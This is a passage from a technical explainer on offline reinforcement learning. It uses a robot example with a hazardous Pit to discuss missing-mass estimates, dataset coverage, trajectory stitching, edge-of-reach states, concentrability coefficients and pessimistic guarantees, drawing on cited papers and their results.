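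The estimate is right on average for the robot, but wrong for most individual datasets. In 37 per cent of datasets of 100 trajectories, exactly one trajectory enters the Pit, and the estimate is 0.01. In nearly all the others it is zero. The average is 0.0037, which is correct. But the estimate is 0.01 when the Pit is already in the data and nothing is missing, and almost always zero when the Pit is missing. These errors tend to cancel out in a problem with thousands of rare states, but they cannot when there is only one rare hazard.

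### Why steps count for less than trajectories

The growth law counts trajectories because the steps within a trajectory depend on one another. Suppose the robot's log contains 50 records per trajectory, and a robot that enters the Pit stays there until the log ends. In a dataset of 100 trajectories, the Pit then accounts on average for almost 1 per cent of the 5,000 records. If the records were independent, the probability of missing the Pit would be below 10⁻²⁰. The actual probability is 0.366, because the robot has only 100 chances to fall in, and the 48 records that follow a fall all describe the same event.

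The Good–Turing estimate also fails when applied to single steps, because the steps are dependent. Pananjady and colleagues show this with a "sticky" process that stays in its current state with probability 1 − p and otherwise jumps to a state chosen at random. With p = 0.01 and 10,000 equally likely states, a log of 10,000 steps contains only about 100 jumps, so about 99 per cent of the states are missing. Yet the estimate is at most 1 per cent on average, because it counts only states that appear exactly once, and a state that appears once usually appears again at the next step.

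Their solution is to leave out a window of neighbouring steps as well as the step under test. The window has to be longer than the mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps before the process's state no longer depends much on where it was. The mean squared error of the estimate is of order (mixing time)/n, up to a logarithmic factor, and no method can do much better in the worst case. In the sticky example the mixing time is between 50 and 200 steps, so 10,000 steps give roughly as much information as 50 to 200 independent samples. This method is for one long log of a process that keeps returning to its states. For a dataset of separate trajectories that end, like the robot's, it is simpler to leave out whole trajectories.

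### From missing states to lost reward

Missing mass leads to a performance guarantee in imitation learning, where the learner tries to do as well as an expert by using the expert's trajectories, without seeing rewards. The simplest method is behaviour cloning, which copies the expert's recorded action in every recorded state. Rajaraman and colleagues worked out how its error depends on the number of states |S|, the horizon H and the number of expert trajectories N when each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. The expert may act differently in the same state at different times, so they keep a separate visited set for each time step.

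If the expert is deterministic, one visit is enough to reveal its action, and the copy can go wrong only in missing states. At each time step, the expected missing mass is at most 4|S|/(9N). This also limits how often, on average, the copy would disagree with the expert in the states that the expert visits. A single wrong action can ruin the rest of the trajectory, at a cost of up to H, and there are H steps at which it can happen. An earlier result by Ross and Bagnell makes this precise: a disagreement rate of ε costs at most H²ε in total reward. Putting the two together, Rajaraman and colleagues show that the expected loss relative to the expert is at most of order

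min{H, |S|H²/N}.

With the constants from their proof, it would take 12 million trajectories to guarantee an average loss of at most 3, or one per cent of the largest possible reward, on a grid of 900 states with a horizon of 300.

No other learner can improve on this rate in every environment. Rajaraman and colleagues prove this with a process in which most states each have a starting probability of 1/(N + 1), the value that contributes most to the missing mass. The expert's action leads to a new state drawn from the starting distribution, and every other action leads to an absorbing state with no reward. In a state missing from the data, the learner has to guess, and it earns nothing more after a wrong guess. The lower bound also holds for a learner that can interact with the environment for N trajectories and ask the expert what to do in each state it visits. Here, that learner gets the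 most information by following the expert throughout, which produces the same data as an ordinary set of N demonstrations.

Knowing the transition probabilities helps, because the learner can then plan its way back after a mistake. For this case, Rajaraman and colleagues give an algorithm whose loss is at most of order |S|H^(3/2)/N when the expert is deterministic.

The robot's behaviour policy is random, so one visit to a state is not enough to estimate how often it chooses each action there. For random experts like this one, Rajaraman and colleagues analyse a learner that chooses actions in each recorded state with their recorded frequencies and picks uniformly at random in states missing from the dataset. Its expected loss relative to the expert is at most of order |S|H²·ln(N)/N. Averaged over possible datasets, errors in the recorded frequencies cancel out, so the loss comes only from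 trajectories that visit a missing state. Because the bound is relative to the expert, even a perfect copy of the robot's behaviour policy would still end in the Pit on one trajectory in a hundred.

The factor H² depends partly on what the learner has to learn. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving a recorded action a low probability. With probability 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions over trajectories, a measure of how much they differ, is at most

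2·ln(|Π|/δ)/n,

where |Π| is the number of policies the learner considers and n the number of trajectories. The horizon does not appear directly in this bound. It returns through |Π| if the policy can change at every step, since ln|Π| is then |S|·H·ln|A| for deterministic policies with |A| actions. If the same rule applies at every step, ln|Π| is only |S|·ln|A|.

### When adding data shrinks the set

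Adding trajectories to a dataset cannot remove a state from the visited set, or from a set defined by a minimum number of visits. The support cannot shrink either, because a mixture of policies gives positive probability to every state that any of them can reach. Threshold sets can lose states because they depend on proportions, and new trajectories can lower a state's proportion.

Suppose the robot's owner adds 900 trajectories from a second policy that always avoids the Ledge. The original 100 trajectories visited the Ledge about ten times, so its frequency falls from 0.1 to 0.01, and at β = 0.05 it drops out of the threshold set. The Ledge is now unusual under the mixture of the two policies, but the dataset contains as much evidence about it as before. A count is therefore the better measure for checking whether a learner has enough evidence, while a frequency is better for alerting an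 operator to unusual behaviour. Density level sets have the same weakness as threshold sets unless the cut-off falls as the dataset grows.

This change does not affect BCQ's action rule, which compares only the actions recorded at the same state. But the rule can exclude "fast" if new data adds enough "careful" actions at the Ledge. If the second policy visited the Ledge 40 times and always chose "careful", the counts there would change from eight "careful" and two "fast" to 48 and two. With its threshold τ at 0.1, BCQ would no longer allow "fast", although the learner would have lost no information about it.

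### Coverage scores for real datasets

Researchers have also tested whether the size of the visited set predicts how well a learner performs. In *Understanding the Effects of Dataset Characteristics on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Schweighofer, Hofmarcher and colleagues proposed a score called state-action coverage, which is the number of distinct state-action pairs in the dataset divided by the number of possible pairs. The number of possible pairs is usually unknown, so in practice they divided by the number of distinct pairs in a reference dataset, which contained everything an online learner had recorded during training. For large datasets they used HyperLogLog, an algorithm that estimates the number of distinct items without storing them all.

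Schweighofer and colleagues collected data in five ways, from random actions to those of a trained expert, in six environments with five random seeds each. They compared coverage with trajectory quality, the average total reward of the recorded trajectories, across the resulting 150 datasets. Variants of deep Q-learning without protection against missing actions needed high coverage to do well, while behaviour cloning needed high quality. Algorithms that keep the learned policy close to the data, including BCQ, did well if either score was high. The study used only environments with discrete actions.

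The later paper *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang, 2025) found a much stronger effect of coverage in factory scheduling. It trained an offline learner to assign operations to machines so that the last operation finishes as early as possible. The training data came from simple dispatching rules, a genetic algorithm, both, or random choices. The paper measured performance as the gap between the learner's finishing time and the best known time, so lower is better.

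| Training data | Coverage relative to dispatching rules | Trajectory quality (0 to 1) | Learner's average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatching rules | 1.00 | 0.58 | 12.34% |
| Genetic algorithm | 2.96 | 0.89 | 13.06% |
| Rules and genetic algorithm | 3.96 | 0.81 | 11.31% |
| Random choices | 7.70 | 0.58 | 10.68% |

The random data gave the best result, although even the best random schedules had an average gap of 28.16 per cent. Van Remmerden and colleagues then added four datasets that mixed some random actions into the dispatching rules. Across all eight datasets, broader coverage went with smaller gaps for the learner (rank correlation −0.946, p = 0.0006). The correlation between trajectory quality and the learner's gap was 0.157 and not significant.

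There are only eight datasets, and several share the same sources. The datasets with added random actions were meant to test whether the learner simply works well with random data. The one with the highest coverage also had the smallest gap, 10.45 per cent, although it still contained all the genetic algorithm's trajectories. But its advantage over purely random data was not significant, and it contained more trajectories than the purely random dataset. van Remmerden and colleagues therefore present this test as supporting evidence, without claiming that coverage is the only cause. In a separate comparison on the smallest training problems, all four original datasets gave nearly the same gap, between 11.61 and 11.94 per cent.

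The advantage of random data also depends on two features of scheduling. Every schedule has the same number of steps, however bad it is, and every step has a reward that reflects the true objective. When van Remmerden and colleagues gave each trajectory a 10 per cent chance of ending at every step, the gap rose to 39.11 per cent with random data and only 27.41 per cent with dispatching rules. Random data also lost its advantage when they replaced the reward with a cruder one or gave it only at the end. The algorithm also matters. Implicit Q-learning, which avoids estimating the values of unrecorded actions, did worst on the random data.

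Scheduling has no equivalent of the Pit, because a bad schedule only wastes time. A robot that chose its actions uniformly at random would soon record all six state-action pairs, including the shortcut, and reach the maximum coverage score. But it would also end in the Pit on one trajectory in twelve, instead of one in a hundred under the behaviour policy.

Coverage scores also ignore what happened after each action and how often the action was recorded. Once the robot's dataset includes "fast", it covers five of the six pairs, whether "fast" has succeeded twice, failed twice or failed a hundred times. Schweighofer and colleagues acknowledge that two datasets with the same score can consist of completely different trajectories. The score also depends on how finely the designer divides the world into states. If the robot recorded its position to the millimetre, almost every record would be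 a new state, and the count would keep rising even if the robot only drove up and down the Hall.

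## States reachable by combining recorded transitions

A count of recorded states or actions doesn't show how they connect. If one trajectory goes from the kitchen to the lift and another from the lift to the roof, a policy can go from the kitchen to the roof, although no recorded trajectory does. Researchers call this trajectory stitching. It is one reason an offline learner can outperform every trajectory in its dataset.

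### The dataset as a graph

The recorded transitions form a graph with a point for each recorded state and an arrow for each transition, labelled with its action. Every possible combination of transitions is a path along these arrows. The reachable set consists of the start and every state that can be reached from it by following the arrows. If the dataset contains only complete trajectories from the start, the reachable set equals the visited set, so combining transitions adds routes but no states. In a dataset of isolated transitions, the reachable set can be smaller than the visited set, because some recorded states may have no recorded route from the start.

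Suppose a robot drives past ten junctions in a row. At each one it can pass a pillar on the left or on the right, and both actions lead to the next junction. There are 20 state-action pairs but 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths. Suppose also that the dataset contains 20 trajectories in which the robot chose left or right with equal probability at each junction. A given pair is missing with probability (1/2)²⁰, about one in a million, so the data almost certainly cover all 20 pairs. They contain a given ten-action path with probability 1 − (1023/1024)²⁰, or about 2 per cent. Nine trajectories are enough to cover every pair with probability at least 0.95, but 3,067 are needed to include a given path with that probability.

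If one action at each junction earns a reward of 1 and the other earns nothing, the best of the 20 trajectories will most often earn 8. A learner that uses the graph finds the path that earns 10, because it can combine rewarded actions from different trajectories. It can use value iteration, which repeatedly sets the value of each recorded pair to its reward plus the discounted value of the best recorded action in the next state. *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a faster version for deterministic environments. Starting from values that are too low, each update uses the larger of a one-step target and a target that follows a recorded trajectory for K steps, which leaves the solution unchanged. If only the last junction gave a reward, one-step updates would need ten rounds to carry its value back to the first junction, but updates with K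 = 5 would need two.

This saving disappears if every action leads to a different place, as in a branching tree.

| | Row of ten junctions | Tree of depth ten |
|---|---|---|
| Paths | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| State-action pairs | 20 | 2,046 |
| Pairs covered by 20 random trajectories, on average | 20 | About 135 |
| Chance that the graph contains a given path | Above 99.99% | About 2% |

Each end point of the tree lies on only one path, so the other trajectories cannot be combined to reach it. Stitching works only where different histories lead to the same state, and whether they do depends partly on how the designer describes a state. If the robot's state included a list of its earlier turns, the row of junctions would become the tree.

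In a continuous space, two trajectories almost never pass through exactly the same point, so the graph is usually a set of separate lines. To connect them, a learner has to work out which recorded states it could move between.

### Adding links between recorded states

The state-constrained learner of Hepburn and colleagues adds such links. It draws an arrow from s to s′ whenever both states are in the dataset and some action is certain to make the move, then updates the value of each arrow:

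Q(s, s′) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, s′) + α · [r(s, s′) + γ · max Q(s′, s″)],

where α is the learning rate and the maximum is over the recorded states s″ that are reachable from s′.

Hepburn and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is never worse than the batch-constrained one. The proof relies on the enlarged graph keeping every recorded arrow. If there are no new arrows, the two learners make identical updates. Each new arrow adds an option to the maximum, which can raise a value but never lower it. They assume a deterministic environment, bounded rewards, finite initial values and a discount factor below 1. The arrows and their rewards must also be correct, because a false arrow could lead to a value that no action can achieve.

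A ten-by-ten maze with four recorded trajectories covering 57 squares illustrates the gain. The batch-constrained learner reached the goal from only 11 of these squares, no more than behaviour cloning did. It could rarely switch trajectories, because few squares had more than one recorded action. The state-constrained learner could step between neighbouring recorded squares and reached the goal from all 57. Much of this advantage came from outside the data, since the researchers had specified that each square is reachable from its neighbours.

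StaCQ, their deep learning version, has to learn the arrows from the dataset. It trains an inverse model I(s, s′), which predicts the action that leads from s to s′, and a forward model f(s, a), which predicts the next state. StaCQ accepts an arrow if

‖f(s, I(s, s′)) − s′‖∞ ≤ ε,

meaning that the predicted action brings the forward model close to s′ in every dimension. Hepburn and colleagues set ε to 0.1. In their preprint, Hepburn and colleagues explain that they measure the error relative to the range of next states that random actions would produce from s, so the tolerance is 10 per cent of that range. They also test only recorded states within the range, because comparing every pair of states would take too long.

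StaCQ then learns values for all accepted arrows, using another network to predict rewards missing from the data. It trains its policy to maximise these values, with a penalty for straying from the best reachable recorded state. Hepburn and colleagues tested it on D4RL, a standard collection of datasets from simulated robots, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The table shows their results averaged over nine datasets of walking and running robots and six of AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot must navigate a maze.

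| Method | Walking and running | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|
| StaCQ | 90.3 | 53.3 |
| RAMBO, which learns a pessimistic model of the environment | 83.7 | 11.2 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 77.0 | 63.0 |
| TD3+BC, which penalises departures from recorded actions | 75.3 | 27.3 |
| BCQ | 66.9 | 19.0 |
| Behaviour cloning | 48.0 | 19.8 |

The 23-point gap between StaCQ and BCQ suggests that the extra links help even when a program has to learn them. But StaCQ also differs from BCQ in other ways, so the links may not account for the whole gap. The first column leaves out three datasets of random actions, on which RAMBO did better than StaCQ. Hepburn and colleagues adjusted StaCQ's main setting for each environment, whereas TD3+BC used one setting for all of them.

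StaCQ's weak point for safety is that it checks one learned model against another trained on the same transitions. To evaluate the robot's unrecorded shortcut, the inverse model would have to predict an action and the forward model its result, and the two predictions could agree and still be wrong. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* proposes SCAS, a method that steers the agent from unfamiliar states, however it reached them, back to valuable states within the dataset's distribution.

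### States at the edge of a model's reach

A learner with a forward model can also generate states that are not in the dataset. Model-based offline methods typically start from a recorded state, run the current policy in the learned model for k steps, and add the simulated trajectory, called a rollout, to the training data. They keep k small because the model's errors accumulate.

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in this procedure. Let ρ(t, π, s) be the probability that a rollout of policy π is in state s at step t. For a deterministic model, they define s as edge-of-reach if

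ρ(k, π, s) > 0 for some policy π, and ρ(t, π, s) = 0 for every policy π and every t from 1 to k − 1.

A rollout can reach the state only at its last step. In a stochastic model, every probability may be above zero, so Sims and colleagues use a small threshold instead of zero, much as the threshold set does for the support.

Suppose a corridor has positions 0 to 20, the dataset covers positions 0 to 5, and the robot moves one position per step. With rollouts of k = 3 steps, a rollout from position 5 can reach position 6 after one step, 7 after two and 8 after three. Position 8 is edge-of-reach, meaning that it appears in the training data as a next state but never as a state in which the robot acts. The learner therefore uses the value of position 8 to update position 7, but nothing corrects the value of position 8. Recorded states do not have this problem, because rollouts start from them.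 The imagined dataset is not coherent in the sense used by Fujimoto and colleagues.

The error can then spread backwards. Sims and colleagues show that if the value at the end of a rollout is wrong by ε, value iteration can pass an error of γᵏ⁻ᵗ · ε to the state-action pair at step t. With γ = 0.99 and k = 5, the pair at step 1 can inherit 96 per cent of the error. The proof gives only an upper bound, so it shows that errors can spread this way but not that they must. As with unrecorded actions, maximisation favours overestimates. In a neural network, raising the value of position 7 can also raise that of position 8, which raises the next target for position 7, and so on.

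To test whether this happens in practice, Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with the simulator's true dynamics. Earlier methods of this kind subtract a penalty where their models are uncertain. With the true dynamics this penalty is zero, so the methods all become the same algorithm and one test covers them all. The table shows average D4RL scores over three datasets per robot. MOBILE is a leading method with such a penalty, and RAVL is the remedy that Sims and colleagues propose.

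| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah | 84.8 | 76.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Hopper | 107.7 | 31.6 | 101.3 | 103.3 |
| Walker2d | 97.6 | 7.6 | 94.9 | 97.0 |

Using a perfect model made the results much worse for Hopper and Walker2d. Results for Halfcheetah fell much less, so the failure is less general than the paper's abstract suggests. Because the model was perfect, model errors cannot have caused the failure.

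They also probably don't cause the overestimates that appear with a learned model and no penalty. The estimated values rose above 10¹⁰. With γ = 0.99, a constant reward adds up to 100 times its size, so these values would require rewards of about 10⁸ per step. But the rewards in the rollouts stayed below 10 and were no higher than the true ones.

A simpler experiment isolates the cause. An agent moved on a plane with known dynamics, and the only change from ordinary online learning was that rollouts stopped after 10 steps instead of 30. The agent improved at first, but then began to aim for places outside its training data. After about 160 rounds, it was reaching edge-of-reach states and ignoring the reward. When Sims and colleagues supplied the correct values for only the edge-of-reach states, which were 0.4 per cent of the states in training, the agent learned successfully.

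Outside such an experiment the correct values are unknown. RAVL (Reach-Aware Value Learning) therefore trains N separate value networks and uses the lowest estimate in each target:

r + γ · minᵢ Qᵢ(s′, π(s′)).

The networks tend to disagree where they have not been trained, so the minimum is especially low at edge-of-reach states. Ten networks were enough for all but one dataset. On V-D4RL, a harder benchmark in which the learner receives only images, RAVL averaged 37.6 against 35.5 for the method it builds on. Results varied by 7 to 12 points between runs, so this difference is weak evidence of an improvement.

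Sims and colleagues argue that earlier methods worked by accident, because their penalties for model uncertainty also penalized edge-of-reach states. In three datasets, the correlations between one such penalty and the disagreement among RAVL's networks were 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27. These correlations are consistent with the argument but leave much of the variation in the penalty unexplained. Sims and colleagues acknowledge that model errors may matter more in environments that are harder to predict, where a learner may need protection against both these errors and edge-of-reach states.

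### Longer rollouts

In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) removed the penalties and used longer rollouts than earlier work. Discounting multiplies the uncertain value at the end of an H-step rollout by γᴴ. With γ = 0.99, this factor is 0.95 for 5 steps, 0.53 for 64 and 0.006 for 512.

The NEUBAY algorithm trains 100 models and ends a rollout when their predictions disagree by more than a chosen limit. The best limit was the largest disagreement on any recorded state-action pair. With this limit, in nearly all tasks with a 1,000-step horizon, a quarter of rollouts lasted at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. Lowering the limit to the 90th percentile of disagreement on recorded pairs shortened the rollouts and cut the average score on D4RL's walking and running tasks from 80.1 to 22.5, with severe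 overestimation. This result, obtained with a different method, supports the diagnosis of Sims and colleagues.

NEUBAY still depends on what the data cover. The best competing method scored 83.6 on the same tasks, and on AntMaze NEUBAY averaged 28.8 against 64.9 for the best model-based competitor. Ni and colleagues found NEUBAY weakest on medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage, where it was among the best methods in only 3 of 15 cases. NEUBAY also trains a policy to perform well on average over all the models that fit the data, so the policy may try unrecorded actions after deployment to find out what they do. A robot trained this way might take the shortcut once to see where it leads, which would be a poor strategy because it could end up in the Pit.

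*Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) identifies the same conflict. Short rollouts rely too heavily on uncertain values, while long ones accumulate model errors. The paper addresses this by working with chunks of several actions at a time.

A learner could also avoid uncertain final values by counting only the rewards within the first H steps. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how this can fail in a chain of H + 3 steps, where a policy that collects immediate rewards can be optimal for the shortened problem but not for the full one. More data of the same kind would not help, because the learner would still be optimizing for the shortened problem.

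### Transitions that succeeded by luck

An arrow in the graph means a transition happened at least once, however unlikely it was. About 23 per cent of datasets of 100 robot trajectories include "fast" at the Ledge but no fall into the Pit. In their graphs, the only arrow for "fast" leads to the Dock, and no route leads to the Pit. If "fast" saves time, a learner will plan to use it, even though it leads to the Pit half the time.

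Recording a fall does not correct this if the learner considers only reachability. "Fast" then has two transitions, one to the Dock and one to the Pit, and a learner that maximises over next states acts as if it could choose between them. Hepburn and colleagues' definition excludes this case, but they suggest extending it in future work to count a state as reachable if it is the most likely outcome of some action. If "fast" led to the Dock with probability 0.51 and to the Pit with probability 0.49, this rule would keep the transition to the Dock and drop the one to the Pit.

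The value Q(Ledge, Dock) also does not distinguish "careful" from "fast", since both can lead to the Dock. If these actions are speeds, StaCQ's inverse model would tend to predict an average of the speeds that led to the Dock, because it minimises squared error. The robot might then drive at a speed not recorded in any trajectory.

A better graph labels each arrow with the share of the action's recorded uses that had that outcome. Ni and colleagues call the result the empirical model and note that it is undefined for unrecorded actions. With enough uses of "fast", the shares approach the true value of one half, but with few uses they can be far off.

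Stitching compounds such errors. Suppose the robot must cross ten ledges in a row, with the same two actions available at each and two recorded uses of "fast" per ledge. A learner chooses "fast" where both uses succeeded and "careful" elsewhere. Its empirical model predicts certain success, but averaged over possible datasets, the robot would reach the end of the row only 26 per cent of the time. Copying one complete successful trajectory carries less of this risk, because a trajectory that depends on many lucky steps will rarely be recorded as a success.

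If the dataset had ten uses of "fast" at each ledge, the chance of a perfect record at any one ledge would fall to one in 1,024, and the robot would reach the end of the row more than 99 per cent of the time. A learner can get the same protection by ignoring arrows for actions with fewer than ten recorded uses, but then either the graph will be smaller or the dataset will have to be much larger.

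## Coverage ratios and the guarantees they give

A minimum number of recorded uses of an action limits how wrong a learner is likely to be about it, but how much a mistake matters depends on how often the new policy takes that action. The robot's behaviour policy chooses "fast" on 2 per cent of its trajectories, so a mistake about "fast" hardly affects it. A policy that always goes to the Ledge and then chooses "fast" takes that action fifty times as often. Both policies use only recorded state-action pairs, so checking whether a policy stays within those pairs does not distinguish between them.

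### Comparing a policy with the data

Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, define the concentrability coefficient of a policy π as

C^π = max d^π(s, a) / μ(s, a),

where d^π(s, a) is the policy's occupancy of a pair, μ(s, a) is the pair's probability in the data, and the maximum is over all pairs. This is single-policy concentrability, and C* is its value for an optimal policy. Both distributions add up to 1, so the coefficient is never below 1. It equals 1 only if the two distributions are identical. All-policy concentrability is the largest coefficient of any policy the learner might consider. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, define it separately at each time step and take the largest value.

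For the policy that always chooses "fast", the ratio is 1/0.1 = 10 at the Ledge, 1/0.02 = 50 for the pair (Ledge, fast), and 0.5/0.01 = 50 at the Pit. Reach probabilities and occupancies give the same ratios here because each of these states can occur at only one time step.

| Policy | Largest ratio | Pair with this ratio | Chance of entering a Pit missing from 100 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
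| Behaviour policy | 1 | Every recorded pair | 0.4% |
| Always Hall | 1.1 | Start, Hall | 0 |
| Always Ledge and "careful" | 12.5 | Ledge, careful | 0 |
| Always Ledge and "fast" | 50 | Ledge, fast | 18% |
| Always "shortcut" | Infinite | Start, shortcut | 0, but the data do not show this |

The last column averages over possible datasets. The Pit is missing from 36.6 per cent of them, and the always-fast policy enters it half the time, which gives 18 per cent. These figures are for policies fixed in advance. Some learners switch to "fast" only when the data contain successes and no falls. This is true of 23 per cent of datasets, so such a learner would enter an unseen Pit about 12 per cent of the time.

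The ratio extends statements about the data to other policies. For any set U of state-action pairs,

d^π(U) ≤ C^π · μ(U).

If unfamiliar pairs make up 1 per cent of the data distribution, they make up at most 50 per cent of the occupancy of a policy with a coefficient of 50. The robot's all-policy coefficient is infinite because of the shortcut and would be 50 without it.

Ratios for whole trajectories would be much larger. Importance sampling, a standard method for evaluating a new policy from old data, weights each recorded trajectory by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. If no action is more than C_A times as likely under the new policy as under the behaviour policy, a weight can reach C_A to the power H. Jiang and Xie show that the number of trajectories needed for an accurate estimate can grow in the same way. In the row of ten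 junctions, a behaviour policy that turns left or right at random gives any fixed route a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, but no state-action pair has a ratio above 2. The smaller ratio is relevant for a learner that uses states, because every route passes through the same junctions.

### Pessimism with one well-covered policy

Many offline algorithms had guarantees only under all-policy concentrability, which a single untried action can rule out. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, require only that the data cover an optimal policy, so that C* is finite. Their algorithm, VI-LCB, is value iteration with a penalty for uncertainty. Each update subtracts an amount that shrinks as the number of recorded uses of the pair grows. With N samples and S states, the expected loss relative to the optimal policy is at most of order

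√(S·C* / ((1 − γ)⁵·N)),

leaving out logarithmic factors. The learner doesn't need to know C*.

The proof has four steps:

1. The penalties are large enough that, with high probability, the learner's estimate of its own policy is no higher than the policy's true value.
2. The learner chooses the policy with the highest estimate, so this estimate is at least as high as its estimate for the optimal policy.
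3. The true loss is therefore no greater than the amount by which the learner underestimates the optimal policy. This amount is at most about twice the sum of the penalties along the optimal policy's trajectories.
4. A pair has about N·μ(s, a) recorded uses, which is at least N·d*(s, a)/C*, where d* is the optimal policy's occupancy. With a penalty of order 1/√(number of uses), the average penalty is at most √(C*/N) times the sum of √d*(s, a). A deterministic optimal policy uses one action in each state, so this sum has at most S terms and, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, is at most √S.

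Together, these steps bound the loss by √(S·C*/N), ignoring horizon factors. Poor data about other policies do not weaken this bound, because the penalties can only lower those policies' estimated values. The coefficient in the robot's guarantee is 1.1 relative to the Hall policy and 50 relative to the always-fast policy, so guaranteeing the same maximum loss in the second case would require about 45 times as much data.

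Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the required number of samples to the order of

S·C* / ((1 − γ)³·ε²),

where ε is the permitted loss. They also prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. Their precise result uses a modified coefficient that is never larger than C*. With γ = 0.99, the new bound is 10,000 times smaller than that of Rashidinejad and colleagues. The improvement comes from reusing all samples in every update and from penalties that take into account how much the outcomes vary.

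For problems with a fixed horizon H, the corresponding number is H⁴·S·C*/ε², where ε is the permitted loss. Some earlier algorithms had matched this rate, but only when ε was very small. With 100 steps and a reward of at most 1 per step, one algorithm's guarantee was optimal only for ε below 0.00001. The bound of Li and colleagues is optimal for every ε, so it also applies to small datasets.

Even an optimal rate can require a lot of data. For 900 states, γ = 0.99, C* = 2 and a permitted loss of one per cent of the largest possible return, the formula gives 1.8 billion samples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

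The loss falls faster with more data when the data come almost entirely from an optimal policy. If C* is below 1 + 1/N, Rashidinejad and colleagues obtain a loss proportional to 1/N, so halving the loss takes twice as much data instead of four times as much. In a problem with a single state, choosing the most common action works better than pessimism on such data. If the best action makes up more than half of the data, the expected loss of this rule falls exponentially with N. The rule would choose the Hall at the robot's Start. It would do badly if most operators had chosen the wrong action, and the data alone may not show whether they did.

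All these guarantees limit the average loss of reward. Suppose reaching the Dock earns 1, entering the Pit earns 0, and rewards are not discounted. A policy within 0.05 of the optimum can still enter the Pit on one trajectory in twenty. To lower this limit to one in 2,000, ε must be 100 times smaller, which by the same formula requires 10,000 times as much data.

### Exploring to bound the ratio for every policy

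A learner that can explore before the dataset becomes fixed can avoid infinite ratios. Jin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their exploration method produces a data distribution μ for which

max P_h^π(s, a) / μ_h(s, a) ≤ 2SAH

at every δ-significant state s and step h. Here the maximum is over all policies and actions, P_h^π(s, a) is the probability that policy π takes action a in state s at step h, and S, A and H are the numbers of states, actions and steps.

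The bound follows from how the method collects its data. For each of the SH combinations of state and step, it trains a group of policies to reach that state at that step. It then draws policies at random from all the groups, so each group produces 1/(SH) of the trajectories. On average, the policies in a group reach their target with at least half the highest possible probability. Once there, they choose uniformly among the A actions. Each state-action pair therefore appears with at least 1/(2SAH) of the highest probability that any policy can give it.

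With five states, three actions and two steps, the bound is 60, and it applies to every policy, including one that takes the shortcut. But the method must also cover "fast", so it has to send the robot to the Ledge on purpose and choose "fast" on half of these visits. A quarter of the visits then end in the Pit.

After exploration, on the order of H⁵S²A/ε² trajectories are enough to find a near-optimal policy for any reward function. With the threshold δ = ε/(2SH²), a trajectory of any policy visits an insignificant state with probability at most HSδ = ε/(2H). These states therefore reduce the expected reward by at most ε/2, so the learner can ignore them.

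The limit of ε/2 fails if one visit can cause a loss greater than H, the largest total reward when each step earns at most 1. In the grid with 900 states, 300 steps and ε = 3, the probability of reaching an insignificant state is bounded by 0.005. If all these states were catastrophic, a policy could satisfy the guarantee and still reach one on one trajectory in 200. Lowering this risk to one in a million would require a δ 5,000 times smaller, and the bound on exploration is inversely proportional to δ.

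Ignoring insignificant states is still safer than ignoring states that the behaviour policy rarely visits, because no policy can reach an insignificant state often. A state that the behaviour policy rarely visits can be much more likely under another policy. For example, the always-fast policy is fifty times as likely to reach the Pit as the behaviour policy is.

Ridel and Cohen improved the coverage bound in 2026. For any policy, their bound limits the sum of the ratios over all significant combinations of state, action and step to the order of SAH, ignoring logarithmic factors. Jin and colleagues' bound allowed each ratio to be as high as 2SAH, so the sum could reach 2(SAH)².

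The method approximates the policy that maximises the sum of the logarithms of the visit probabilities. A probability close to zero has a very negative logarithm, so the best policy visits every combination it can reach. At the exact maximum, the ratios of any other policy add up to at most SAH, so they average at most 1. To approach this maximum, the learner receives a reward of 1/(c + N) for each combination, where N is the number of earlier visits and c is a constant. The reward falls with each visit, which pushes the learner towards combinations it has rarely tried. A single run of an online learner replaces the separate runs for each state and step.

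If the eventual reward comes from a limited class, the new method needs on the order of H³SA/ε² + H⁴S²A/ε trajectories. An earlier method had the same first term but a second term of H⁶S⁴A⁴/ε, which is larger than the first unless ε is very small. For arbitrary rewards, Ridel and Cohen prove that at least H³S²A/ε² trajectories are necessary when the transition probabilities can change between steps. A 2021 algorithm had already reached this rate.

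The new method requires less exploration, but a policy's total probability of visiting combinations outside the significant set can still be of order ε/H. Even one visit to an omitted state can be catastrophic.

### Stopping at the edge of the known set

*MOReL* (Kidambi et al., 2020) divides state-action pairs into known and unknown and builds this division into the learned model of the environment. A pair is known if the data guarantee that the learned transition probabilities are within α of the true ones in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any event. All other pairs are unknown, even if the model happens to be accurate for them.

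The learner then adds an absorbing state called HALT to its model. Every unknown pair leads straight to HALT, where each step has a reward of −κ. Known pairs keep their learned transitions and ordinary rewards. The learner then plans a policy in this modified model.

Suppose the robot's learner counts a state-action pair as known after ten recorded uses. In the typical dataset of 100 trajectories, neither action at the Ledge has that many, so both lead to HALT in the model, and so does the shortcut. The Hall is then the only route to the Dock in the model, so the learner takes it.

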